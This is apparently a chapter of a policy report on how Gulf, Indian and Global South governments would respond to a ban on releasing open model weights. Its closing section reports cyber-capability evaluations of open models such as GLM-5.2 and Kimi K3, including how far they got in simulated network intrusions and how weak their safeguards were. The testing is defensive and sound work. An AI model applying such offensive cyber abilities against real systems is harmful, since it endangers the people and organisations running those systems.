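On paper, the US Commerce Department could quickly restrict Gulf developers from releasing model weights. It wrote the July rule without a public comment period, as American export law allows, and it could amend the rule the same way. It would only have to add a condition that bars anyone from publishing the weights of models above a certain threshold if they were trained on the licensed chips. The Gulf developers would then have to comply or find other hardware, and Huawei's weaker chips are a poor substitute in large training runs.

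Neither rule contains such a condition. Both concern who receives the chips and who uses them, and the November rule even deleted the old American control on model weights. Oddly, a Chinese company may not rent much computing power in Abu Dhabi, but it may download K2 Horizon, which was produced with someone else's computing power. One passage in the November rule might be stretched to cover open weights. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the rule's preamble as applying the licence requirement where a data centre's customer is "providing SI models to a D:5 company". "SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's term for AI in general, and a D:5 company is one from China or another embargoed country. Read literally, publishing weights for everyone supplies them to Chinese companies too. BIS presumably had commercial work for Chinese clients in mind, and American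 export rules generally leave published information alone, so I would not expect the passage to be used this way, though an official who wanted to restrict open weights could cite it.

The United States could decide the Gulf position on a release rule by threatening the supply of chips, but it currently has no policy that would lead it to do so. The Trump administration favours open weights, and an Emirati model built on American chips competes with Qwen and DeepSeek for the same users. The United Arab Emirates could also respond to a threat by bargaining with its investment and military help, since the July rule cites more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States and Emirati help in recent military operations.

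If Washington changed its mind about limits on releasing weights and Beijing agreed, the Gulf states would have little room to refuse. The Emirates would face American pressure over chips. Saudi Arabia would face pressure from both powers, because its strongest model comes from a Chinese company and China's draft export rules would require an ordinary licence for the private delivery of any model they cover. MIRI's assumption that other states will follow the two powers therefore seems sounder for the Gulf than for France.

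### What the Gulf governments have signed

Saudi Arabia and the UAE signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023. They also joined the ministerial statement at the Seoul summit of May 2024, whose signatories agreed to work on identifying thresholds above which a frontier model's risks would be severe unless reduced. The ministers gave help with chemical or biological weapons as an example of such a risk. Qatar signed neither text. The UAE also signed the Paris statement of 2025, which endorses AI that is both "open" and "safe".

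At the Seoul summit, the Technology Innovation Institute and G42 went further than the ministers. With fourteen other companies, including Mistral and Z.ai, they promised to set risk thresholds for their models and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. For a developer that publishes weights, this amounts to a voluntary release limit. However, each developer sets its own thresholds, and nobody can enforce the promise. The institute's later Falcon models are also too small to have tested it.

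The Gulf states have not followed Washington at the United Nations. None of them opposed the scientific panel on AI that the United States voted against in February 2026. But they risked nothing with that vote, and they may act differently when their access to chips is at stake. Whether they join WAICO would be better evidence of their position. China has promised its members easier access to Chinese technology, which would be more useful to HUMAIN than to MBZUAI, but Washington would notice if they joined.

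None of these texts deals with publishing weights. The closest thing to a Gulf argument on the subject is Xing's statement to Reuters that K2 Horizon was also meant to show policymakers and regulators that "openness and competitive performance are not mutually exclusive". But Xing speaks for a university, not the government, and he was responding to the claim that openness produces weaker models, which is not the argument that supporters of a ban make.

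Judging by their interests, the Gulf governments could accept a ban that applied only to models with proven dangerous abilities, if Arabic models and smaller ones stayed exempt. They have already endorsed the idea of such thresholds, and they would be among the last producers to reach one. The Emirates would resist a limit based on computation, and both the Emirates and Saudi Arabia would object to one run by the United States and China alone. I expect they would ask for something in return, most likely a supply of chips that does not lapse every April. The United States could grant that more easily than it could promise France never to cut off foreign users, because it has already written most of the terms for the chips.

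## India's approach to open models

At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said that some countries and companies regard AI as a strategic asset that they must develop in secret, and that India disagreed. He argued that once codes are open and shared, "millions of young minds can make them safer and better", and asked delegates to develop AI as a "Global Common Good" (Prime Minister's Office, *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). Xi makes nearly the same claim for China, but China has strong models of its own to share, while India mainly uses models that other countries publish.

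### The precedent of payments and identity

Indian officials explain their AI policy by comparing it with what they call digital public infrastructure, the basic digital systems on which banks, companies and public offices build their own services. The two best known are Aadhaar, the national identity database, and UPI (Unified Payments Interface), which lets customers of different banks pay each other by phone. In *Democratising AI in India* (2026), a Press Information Bureau briefing issued before the summit, the government describes AI as following the same path.

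The IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in March 2024 with a budget of about 104 billion rupees (roughly $1.2 billion), applies this idea to AI. It offers startups and researchers more than 38,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run models, at 65 rupees an hour, which the bureau puts at nearly a third of the average world price. A shared platform called AIKosh held 7,541 datasets and 273 models in February 2026, and a translation and speech service called Bhashini covers more than 36 languages. The budget is small by the standards of the countries discussed so far. Macron wants to raise €50 billion for Mistral, more than forty times as much.

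The government's Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser went further in its December 2025 white paper, *Democratising Access to AI Infrastructure*. According to KNN India, the paper proposes treating data, computing power and models as digital public goods, with open-source model hubs alongside subsidised computing. GovInsider's *India looks towards a DPI approach to open up AI infrastructure* adds that the approach is meant to let many parties develop AI together while keeping control of their data.

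The comparison with UPI supports low-cost access better than it supports published weights. Any bank or payment company that meets the rules can connect to UPI, but none downloads its own copy. A central operator runs the system and can correct faults or disconnect a fraudulent participant. UPI therefore resembles API access to a model more than it resembles an open-weight model. India could build public AI services in the style of UPI under a release ban, provided that an Indian body held a strong model to run. Obtaining that model would be harder than building the services.

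### The guidelines of November 2025

India's national guidelines also lean against limits on models. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh and colleagues, 2025), written by a committee appointed by the IT ministry, recommend governing the applications of AI through existing regulators and leaving the underlying technology alone. France, Germany and Italy took the same position in 2023 when they opposed duties on foundation models. The committee sees no need for a separate AI law at present. One of its seven principles, "Innovation over Restraint", gives responsible innovation priority over caution when other things are equal. It advises regulators to focus on real and present harm and to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless necessary.

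A ban on releasing weights would go against each of these recommendations, because it would govern the technology, apply before any harm had occurred and work by prohibition. The guidelines leave room for exceptions. The committee lists loss of control over AI systems and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure among the risks that India must manage, and its long-term plan includes new laws for "emerging risks and capabilities". In December 2025, the Press Information Bureau (2025) stressed that the guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems". None of these passages is about releasing weights, which the committee does not discuss.

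The term "systemic risk" shows how differently India and the EU approach the subject. Under the EU's AI Act, a model poses systemic risk because it is very capable. Ravindran and colleagues use the term for disruptions in the supply of AI caused by market concentration, geopolitical instability or changes in regulation. By that definition, a foreign government that cut off access to a model, or a treaty that prevented the publication of new ones, would create a systemic risk for India.

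Another part of the guidelines fits open weights less well. The committee favours what it calls a techno-legal approach, in which engineers build legal requirements into a system so that it enforces them automatically. This works when someone runs the system centrally, but not once users hold the weights. Modi's speech raised the same problem when he praised open code and then called for watermarks and labels that show when content comes from AI. A company can watermark everything its online service produces, but the owner of a private copy can switch the watermark off. Indian officials have not said how they would reconcile open release with built-in controls.

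### The New Delhi Declaration

India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the declaration that ended the summit and lists 90 states, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development as endorsers. The United States and Britain, which refused to sign the Paris statement a year earlier, endorsed this one, as did China, France, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Qatar is not on the list.

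The passage on openness is much more cautious than Modi's speech. The endorsers agree that "open-source AI applications and other accessible AI approaches, where appropriate" can help people spread AI systems and adapt them to new sectors. An application is a product built on a model, so the endorsers are not saying that anyone should publish weights. "Other accessible AI approaches" could include a cheap API, and "where appropriate" lets each government decide when openness is unwise. States that support a release ban and states that oppose any limit could both sign this.

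The declaration's endorsers "take note of" a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which is weaker than adopting it. The declaration describes the charter as a voluntary and non-binding framework to promote access to basic AI resources, support locally relevant innovation and strengthen AI ecosystems, while respecting national laws. The charter gives no country a right to any model. India had hoped for something broader. Before the summit, a working group it chaired with Egypt and Kenya aimed to promote AI resources as "global public goods", but that phrase does not appear in the declaration.

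The declaration's paragraph on security recognises the importance of secure systems, "industry-led voluntary measures" and suitable policy frameworks. It also mentions a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of testing tools and good practices. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and contains no threshold, no list of dangerous abilities and no promise to hold back any model. At Seoul in 2024, ministers, including India's, had agreed to work on thresholds. The companies at New Delhi also made voluntary commitments, one of which concerns data on how people use AI, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026).

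India probably could not have had both the American signature and a binding limit, given that Kratsios rejected global governance at the same summit. The omission of a limit is therefore better evidence of what wide agreement required than of what India wanted. Still, India drafted the agenda around development and diffusion, and nothing suggests that it asked for a limit and failed to get one.

### Indian models and the foreign models beneath them

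India is also trying to train its own models. The IndiaAI Mission received more than 500 proposals and chose twelve developers, including Sarvam AI, Soket AI, Tech Mahindra and BharatGen, a project led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. In the first phase, the mission offered four startups support worth up to 25 percent of their computing costs, with 40 percent of that support as a grant and 60 percent in exchange for equity. Officials say the purpose is technological self-reliance and relevance to Indian languages, neither of which requires publishing the models.

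Sarvam, the best-known Indian developer, has released open models. In May 2025 it released Sarvam-M, a 24-billion-parameter model built by retraining Mistral Small, a French open-weight model. At the New Delhi summit, where the government presented several Indian foundation models, Sarvam launched two that it says it trained from scratch, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. It later released them under the Apache 2.0 licence. BharatGen presented a model with 17 billion parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is more than 25 times the size of the largest of these. Parameter counts are a crude guide to ability, but a threshold set near the ability of today's best closed models would not restrict any Indian developer for some time.

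Indian companies that build products depend much more on foreign models. Business Standard's *Why China's AI model export rethink may force India to revisit AI* reports that over the past two years they have used models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta alongside China's Qwen and DeepSeek, choosing whichever gave the best balance of ability, cost and performance. There are no reliable figures for each country's share of this use. Industry estimates rank India as Anthropic's second-largest market by consumption, which suggests that much of the dependence is on American services rather than downloaded weights.

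French weights matter to India because of Sarvam's early work and a newer project. Shivam reports that in March 2026 Sarvam joined Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition, whose members, including Mistral, Perplexity and Thinking Machines Lab, pool data, research and computing power to develop open frontier models. If the coalition succeeds, Sarvam will have helped build a model it could not afford alone. A release ban would then affect India as a producer as well as a user, and sooner than the size of Sarvam's own models would suggest.

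### Reactions to American and Chinese controls

The American order of June 2026 applied to India as it did to every other foreign country. Access to Anthropic's Fable 5 resumed on 1 July, but Mythos 5 remained available only to the original members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected defenders. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the IT ministry, said that India was seeking to join as one of the "trusted countries", according to Financial Express' *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs*. The ministry could not wait, so it had begun testing critical software with other models, which he put at 60 to 70 percent as capable as Mythos. He did not explain how he measured this. The government also sped up work on Indian frontier models.

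Krishnan asked for access to Mythos and prepared for a possible refusal. He did not denounce the restriction or call for the model's weights to be published. Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, told Financial Express that India should ask for the treatment given to allies, or at least a transparent framework for trusted partners, rather than settle for access at Washington's discretion. Jaspreet Bindra of the consultancy AI&Beyond feared that case-by-case approval would turn access into a bargaining tool.

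Companies have been considering open weights as their own fallback. Bindra said that GLM-5.2 and Qwen could run much more cheaply on Indian machines, with no per-use fees and complete freedom to adapt them, though he warned that the United States might read widespread adoption as a political signal. Thomas Vallianeth, another Trilegal partner, called model access "a supply-chain risk" and recommended more self-hosted open models, small language models and contracts that allow for political disruption. These views come from advisers who are paid to identify such risks, two of them at the same firm, so they are better evidence of the advice that some businesses receive than of what most businesses have done.

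The fallback then began to look uncertain too, as China drafted its own export controls. *China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall*, a column in The Indian Express, concedes that almost nothing changes for exporters today but argues that Beijing can now slow or stop the flow whenever it chooses. It notes that the draft requires a licence for weights, which would make foreigners independent, but not for API access, which keeps them dependent on a Chinese provider. This is a better argument for reading the draft as leverage than the comparison with rare earths, though it would be stronger if the licence for open release were not automatic. The Indian government does not appear to have commented publicly on the draft.

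Some Indians see an opportunity for their country. Mozammil Ahmad, a Delhi lawyer, told Business Standard that as the United States and China restrict access to their best systems, customers may come to value a neutral country they can trust to keep AI available. India would need stronger models, or firm rights to use other countries' models, before it could offer that.

### Opposition or a bargain

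No Indian official seems to have taken a public position on a release ban, so any prediction has to rest on the statements above and on how India has dealt with other technologies. This evidence supports two different inferences.

One possibility is that India would reject any ban as a denial of access. Modi's speech, the committee's preference for regulating uses, and India's history with nuclear technology all support this view. India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons and bars all other members from acquiring them, and its governments have long called the treaty discriminatory. A release ban that exempted companies selling API access, most of them American, would invite the same complaint, as would the special powers that MIRI's draft gives the United States and China.

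But India has accepted intrusive limits when they applied equally or when it received something valuable in return. It ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, which binds every member alike, and destroyed its stockpile. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control exports of nuclear technology, agreed to allow sales of civilian nuclear equipment to India although it remained outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In exchange, India put its civilian reactors under international inspection.

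The other inference is that India would accept a high threshold in exchange for guaranteed access. The best evidence is Krishnan's request to join Glasswing, which shows the government seeking controlled access to a dangerous closed model. Mint's column *Act now to keep the most advanced AI models within India’s reach* made the underlying argument eight months before the American order. Its author had favoured open weights until OpenAI explained that it had deliberately kept gpt-oss less capable than the frontier because users could remove the safeguards. The column argues that if this is the only way to make open models safe, Indian developers who rely on them will fall further behind, so India should negotiate access with the companies that make the best models.

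I find the second inference more convincing, provided that the threshold depends on proven dangerous abilities. India's stated uses for AI, such as translation, crop advice and reading medical images, don't require such abilities, and its own models are far from any such threshold. A threshold based on computation would be less acceptable to India because it would apply to the public computing programme and look like a limit on development.

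After the June order, India could hardly rely on a guarantee of API access, so it would have good reason to ask for weights that Indian institutions could hold privately under agreed security rules. Those weights could be stored on a secure cluster of 3,000 advanced GPUs that, according to the guidelines, the government is building for "sovereign and strategic applications".

Price would be another difficulty, since a right to buy access does little for a state health service or small startup that cannot afford American prices. Indian negotiators would probably want a ban to come with cheap access for public services, or at least the freedom to publish the weights of any model below the threshold. Washington has not yet offered India even the more limited access to Mythos that India requested, so for now Indian officials have little reason to give up the weights they can download.

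## Access to open models in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia

Most countries in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia train few or no large models, and their governments defend open models mainly as users. A ministry in Kampala or Santiago can download a model that a company in Hangzhou or California spent millions of dollars to train, fine-tune it on local languages and run it on its own machines. No developer in these regions publishes a model close to the frontier. A ban on releasing models above a set threshold would therefore restrict almost none of their own companies, but would end the supply of new foreign models above it.

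### What open weights save

Adapting an open model is cheap because the downloaded weights already hold most of what the model needs. Developers usually continue training the model on text in local languages, then on example questions and answers so that it follows instructions in those languages. Training a model of 32 billion parameters on another 100 billion tokens takes about 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP, at six operations per parameter per token. That is less than half a percent of Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.2, and sixteen H100 chips could do it in about two weeks.

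As in the Gulf, language matters almost as much. The Center for a New American Security found that Chinese open-weight models outperform American ones in many languages, including less widely spoken ones (CNAS 2025). But a general model still tends to be far weaker in Luganda or Javanese than in English, and a local team that has the weights can correct this without asking the developer.

Governments also want to keep sensitive data at home and avoid losing access to AI models. According to CNAS (2026), countries increasingly regard open weights as the most practical way to avoid being tied to one supplier. Sharma (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that Malaysians have described Chinese open models as "something you can control", though she thinks this control has limits, for reasons discussed below.

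### The African Union, BRICS and Brazil

The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, which its Executive Council endorsed in July 2024, treats AI as a means of development. Its five areas of work are using AI's benefits, building capabilities, reducing risks, attracting investment and cooperating across borders. Open models would help with the first two, though the strategy focuses mainly on what African states lack, such as data, computing power and skills.

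The leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, took a more direct position at their summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. Its members include Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa, Egypt and Ethiopia, as well as China, Russia and India. Brazil's state news agency presented their statement as a call for open-source AI and the worldwide sharing of technology (Cardoso (2025), in *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI*). The statement itself is more guarded. The leaders encourage open-source development "in line with national policies and priorities", which lets each member decide when to stop doing so (BRICS). They also encourage "resource-efficient, specialized, and open foundational models", which describes a small model for farm advice better than one with three trillion parameters.

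Other passages would make a release ban harder to accept. The leaders say every country has a right to "benefit from, develop, and use AI", and they want no barriers to AI development or supply chains. They also warn that if a few actors controlled artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most mental work, it could create "new forms of technological dependence". A ban that left the strongest models with a handful of American and Chinese companies would come close to the situation they warn about.

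Yet the same leaders ask developers to design AI systems so that misuse, including computer attacks, can be detected and prevented, which is hard once the weights are public. The statement does not resolve this conflict, and its guidelines cover only civilian AI.

At the summit, which Brazil hosted, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva said that AI must not be "a privilege for the few" (D'Auria, in *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*). In July 2024 his government announced a plan to spend about 23 billion reais, then roughly $4 billion, over four years, partly on a supercomputer and on models trained in Portuguese. But SoberanIA, a government-backed Brazilian language model, was closed at launch. Like France, Brazil seems to want both a national supplier and open models from others, though only the open models depend on foreign companies continuing to publish them.

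### Local models on foreign weights

The best count of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China is the Sovereign AI Index from CNAS. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, an article in the newsletter Consensus Drift by a co-author of the index, analyses the data. In January 2026 the index listed 50 language-model projects, and the developers of 40 had disclosed how they built their models. Of those 40 teams, 17 trained from scratch, 19 started from someone else's open weights, and four did both.

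Meta's Llama accounted for 14 of the 36 base models that these teams named, Mistral's models for seven, Google's Gemma for six and Alibaba's Qwen for five. American companies supplied nearly two thirds of the 36. Qwen gained one new project in each quarter of 2025, two of them in Thailand and one in Uganda. These figures count projects, not users, so a project that a whole civil service relies on counts the same as a pilot.

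AI Singapore, the national programme behind the SEA-LION models, took a recent version of Qwen and trained it further on text in Southeast Asian languages, including Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese and Burmese. It then trained the model to answer questions in those languages. The team has also built versions on Llama and Gemma. Sharma describes this mix of American and Chinese base models as a deliberate hedge against dependence on either country.

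Chile's national AI centre leads the Latam-GPT project with institutions elsewhere in the region. The team took Llama, an American model, and trained it further on Latin American text, mostly in Spanish and Portuguese. Both languages are well represented on the internet, so the main gain was knowledge of the region's laws, institutions and everyday usage, which models trained largely on English text tend to get wrong.

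In Uganda, the non-profit Sunbird AI adapted Qwen to understand most of the country's languages. Even a model from 2025 will be usable for translation and public information for some years, so a ban on releasing new weights would take time to harm these uses.

MIRI's draft treaty would affect this work more directly than a release ban would. The 32-billion-parameter example above would need approval because it exceeds 10^22 FLOP. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens would use about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which exceeds the draft's cap on further training of existing models, even if the team were only adapting the model to a new region.

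### The United Nations record

At the UN, these governments have spoken mostly about access to technology. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted, by consensus, the Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI capacity-building that Xi later cited. Its more than 140 co-sponsors asked richer states to help developing countries with AI and called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment. The resolution is not binding, but a state could cite it to argue against restrictions on models.

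A year later, Resolution 79/325 set up the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. It lists "open-source software, open data and open AI models" among the Dialogue's themes, according to a consultation paper by an Indian research centre and a network that promotes free expression online (CCG and GNI (2026)). Governments had therefore agreed, again by consensus, that the UN should discuss open models, but not on what to say about them.

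The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The consultations beforehand drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first (IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026)). Supporters of a release ban would therefore be appealing to safety, which governments ranked below capacity-building.

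*Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, reached a similar conclusion from the statements. It found that delegations disagreed about human rights, which the statement by the Group of 77 and China (2026), the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention. Delegations also offered very little on a forum that could keep AI from endangering peace or security. The post identified universal access to the technology as the only recurring theme on which states might make commitments.

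Open models had only a small part in the outcome. The co-chairs, El Salvador and Estonia, named four areas of convergence, and the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* summarises them without mentioning open models. It does list access to "relevant technologies and resources" and calls for "capacity, not access alone". A government with capacity could use open weights, but the phrase would also fit an offer of training and computing time instead of weights.

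The more explicit support for open models came from statements and events around the conference. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asked delegates to promote open-source AI for local uses in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). It also called for mandatory technology transfer and a global fund to pay for AI infrastructure. China held its own panel on open source at a UN summit in Geneva that week, with officials from Russia, Pakistan, Zambia and the Maldives among the speakers, according to Semafor's *China pitches the world on open-source AI* (2026). The speakers repeatedly argued that a few rich countries should not keep the benefits of AI to themselves. The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027.

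### Ethiopia's telephones and the price of free weights

Critics argue that free weights can create a new dependence. Sharma supports this by comparing Chinese models with the telephone networks that Chinese companies built abroad. In 2006 ZTE, a state-controlled equipment maker, offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in Chinese state credit for a national network. Ethiopia accepted because the deal preserved its control, whereas Western lenders wanted it to open up its economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years.

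The drawbacks appeared later. Ethiopia had awarded very large contracts without competition, with repayments that ran for over a decade, and it could no longer do without the network. To recover some bargaining power, it split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei, so its alternative supplier was also Chinese. The United States found a similar dependence expensive to undo. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural American networks, but the approved costs rose to $4.98 billion, and the work is unfinished.

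Sharma thinks open weights now tie countries to Chinese suppliers, as cheap credit did earlier. The weights are free, but a ministry needs chips, cloud services, software and trained engineers to use them, and Chinese companies sell or sponsor all of these. Huawei opened a cloud region in Egypt along with an Arabic language model, and it has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei's chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. Eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's latest model running on the day it came out. As engineers learn these tools and build on them, changing suppliers becomes harder, and the country has to return to the same supplier for each new model.

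Sharma concedes that the comparison fails in places, since nobody can switch off a downloaded model or charge for it again, and moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days. She calls a ministry that could retrain on an American model next quarter a "shopper". That describes the present fairly well, since the index has more American base models than Chinese ones. Her warning is a forecast about switching costs that have yet to build up.

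The dependence extends beyond China, since African projects also rely heavily on American cloud services and grants, as Sharma notes. Two coalitions of civil-society groups told the Dialogue that American and Chinese companies control over 90 percent of the world's AI data-centre capacity (CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*). They point out that even open models often depend on proprietary hosting, and want a public computing facility that researchers in developing countries could use (Third World Network).

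This argument gives the adopting countries little reason to support a release ban. They depend on others for chips, clouds and the next version of the model, and they would still need all of these under a ban. They would lose open weights, the one part they can keep without anyone's permission. An American official might answer that free weights help sell the rest, so fewer free weights would mean fewer Huawei data centres. That may be right, but a government in Addis Ababa would then be buying access from an American company, and the events of June 2026 gave it reason to doubt that this was safer.

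### The shocks of 2026

Before 2026, the usual worry was that open models would fall behind closed ones. Since then, adopters have had more reason to worry that companies might stop releasing open models. Meta withheld its Muse Spark model because, its AI chief Alexandr Wang said, it was "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form. Before Meta added safeguards, internal tests had put the model's chemical and biological abilities in the company's "high risk" class. The decision concerned one model, but Meta's Llama family was the most common base for national projects. Alibaba, the main Chinese source, was also keeping some of its Qwen models closed.

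The American order against Anthropic in June pushed buyers towards open weights. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised its customers worldwide to use them, according to Lawfare.

China's draft export controls in October then cast doubt on that alternative. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS wrote in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (2026) that they might mark a turn away from China's long support for open weights. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke is less alarmed, arguing in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is not stopping the flow "but is making clear that it can". Her reading fits the text better, since the draft offers automatic licences for open release. If Beijing did stop the flow, the start-ups and research institutes that chose Chinese models to avoid Silicon Valley would have the most to lose.

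New models may also become scarcer, although no government has restricted weights. The American rule of November limits the computing power that Chinese companies can rent abroad. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, who said that the gap between the company's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all such access. For a ministry in Bangkok that builds on Chinese models, that delay would have much the same effect as a ban.

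These events could lead a government to decide either that it needs more open weights from more countries, or that it cannot count on any foreign weights and must train its own. Consensus Drift reports that European projects are already turning to training from scratch, and says some countries might do the same instead of adapting Llama or Qwen. Few African governments could afford to. For the others, the practical response is to use several base models, as Singapore does, and keep copies of the models they have.

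### What a ban would cost each kind of government

A release ban would at first have little effect on governments that train their own models. Developers in these regions are far below any threshold set near today's best models, and some would be unaffected even above it because their models are closed. The index classes both Brazil's SoberanIA and an administrative pilot by Vietnam's Viettel as closed. These governments would mainly lose the option of gaining attention later by publishing a strong model, as the United Arab Emirates has done.

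Governments that adapt foreign models would lose more, though slowly. SEA-LION and Latam-GPT would keep working, and their teams could keep improving them using their current bases. But the gap between those bases and the best closed models would widen each year, and an old base limits what local training can add. Negotiators could offer to deliver newer weights privately, as India might request. That would suit a ministry that uses a model internally, but not most of these projects, because 43 of the 50 in the index publish their own weights or plan to. An adapted model keeps nearly all the abilities of its base, so if the base is too dangerous to publish, the Chilean or Ugandan version is too. A project meant for a whole continent would then have to be restricted to approved institutions.

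A ban on releasing weights would affect governments that only use models differently, depending on how they use them. A government that runs downloaded models on its own servers, perhaps because its law keeps health records inside the country or because its connections are poor, would have no newer model to install. One that already buys API access might hardly notice the ban at first, but it would eventually pay more. Any company may host a model such as Qwen under its permissive licence, so hosts compete on price, whereas only the developer and its chosen partners can sell a closed model. The guaranteed cheap access that India might ask for would offset some of these losses, but not the risk of being cut off.

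The threshold therefore matters most to countries that adapt open models. Like India, they would find a test of dangerous abilities easier to accept than a limit on computation. But a general model that is good at translation may also be good at hacking, so even a careful test would eventually exclude the base models they want. They would then have reason to ask for computing power, data and money to help them build safer ones.

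These governments could not stop a ban agreed by the United States and China, because they publish none of the models it would restrict. But they hold most of the votes in the UN General Assembly, and both powers want them as customers. If the two powers went ahead without them, China could use its promise of easier exports to members of WAICO, which it leads, to offer those members weights privately. The poorest users would then have to choose between an American subscription and WAICO membership.

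## Whether producers stay open as their models become more dangerous

Governments formed their views on open weights when the best open models trailed the best closed ones and few open models could do serious harm. Open models are now catching up, and more of them could do serious harm. A release ban would change little for producers who would hold back dangerous models anyway, but it would become more restrictive with each new model for those who intend to keep publishing.

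### Two predictions about openness

Some analysts expect producers to publish their models only while they give up little by doing so. A company that trails its rivals could not sell its model for much, and its government loses little by letting it publish. A leading model would earn more as a paid service, and a government might prefer to keep private a model that could break into a ministry's network. Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported in July that policy analysts thought Beijing might soon change its rules because models such as GLM-5.2 were catching up so quickly. In November, Charles Li of TeamT5, which tracks cyber activity in Asia, told Bloomberg's Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees these cyber abilities as strategic assets.

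Others think countries have reasons to release open models even when they are not behind. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, argues that the Chinese Communist Party extends its reach by spreading Chinese AI, since foreign users come to depend on it. Washington has a matching worry. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that America's bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. A government that valued openness for its influence abroad would want its companies to keep releasing open models after they had caught up.

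However, a model can become capable of serious harm before its developer catches up. Remler therefore wants governments to judge Chinese models by what they can do rather than by how far behind they are. A government that cared only about its lead might keep releasing weights well after they became dangerous.

### What the tests measured

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the American government, judged the cyber ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 similar to that of Opus 4.6, a closed model Anthropic released four months before GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop attacks on software, and they blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models used for comparison. CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai published the weights. Remler recommends publishing such assessments within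 72 hours of a model's release, which would warn defenders sooner but still be too late to prevent the release.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives detailed results from the joint British and American test of Moonshot's Kimi K3. On the 41 browser flaws, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 never reached the most severe outcome, letting an attacker run any code on the target, while the most capable closed models reached it on an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11, and the leading American models to between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it access to the network.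 They noted that the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there does not imply success against a well-run company.

The 70 short tasks in AISI's own earlier tests range from 18 that a technically trained novice could usually solve to eight that need at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at every level of difficulty. AISI thinks its method slightly understates what open models can do, because its testers made no special effort to get the best out of them.

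Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, did better still. In tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment that was not identical. The gap was much smaller in Anthropic's tests, where GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12 percent of attempts and Anthropic's own restricted Mythos model did so in 14 percent. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for testing open models before release, so other testers should repeat the comparison. Both results may be right, since writing one working attack is a smaller task than carrying out a multi-stage intrusion.

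Z.ai says in *GLM-5.3*, its description of the model, that every improvement over GLM-5.2 came from further training of the same base model, and that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected." A developer can push a model past a danger threshold without building a new base model, so states that set such a threshold would have to test each version.

These tests measure ability, which is only part of what a treaty negotiator needs to know. They don't measure the added risk of open release, which is the difference between the harm people do with a model once its weights are public and the harm they would have done with the same model behind an API. UK AISI and CAISI published their findings on Kimi K3 four days before the date Moonshot had promised for the weights, so the model's willingness to help with attacks was a choice Moonshot had made about its own service, not a result of openness.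 The testers also switched off the system-level safeguards on the American closed models to measure their full ability. An attacker using the public version of a closed model faces those safeguards, so the practical gap between open and closed models may be narrower than the scores suggest.

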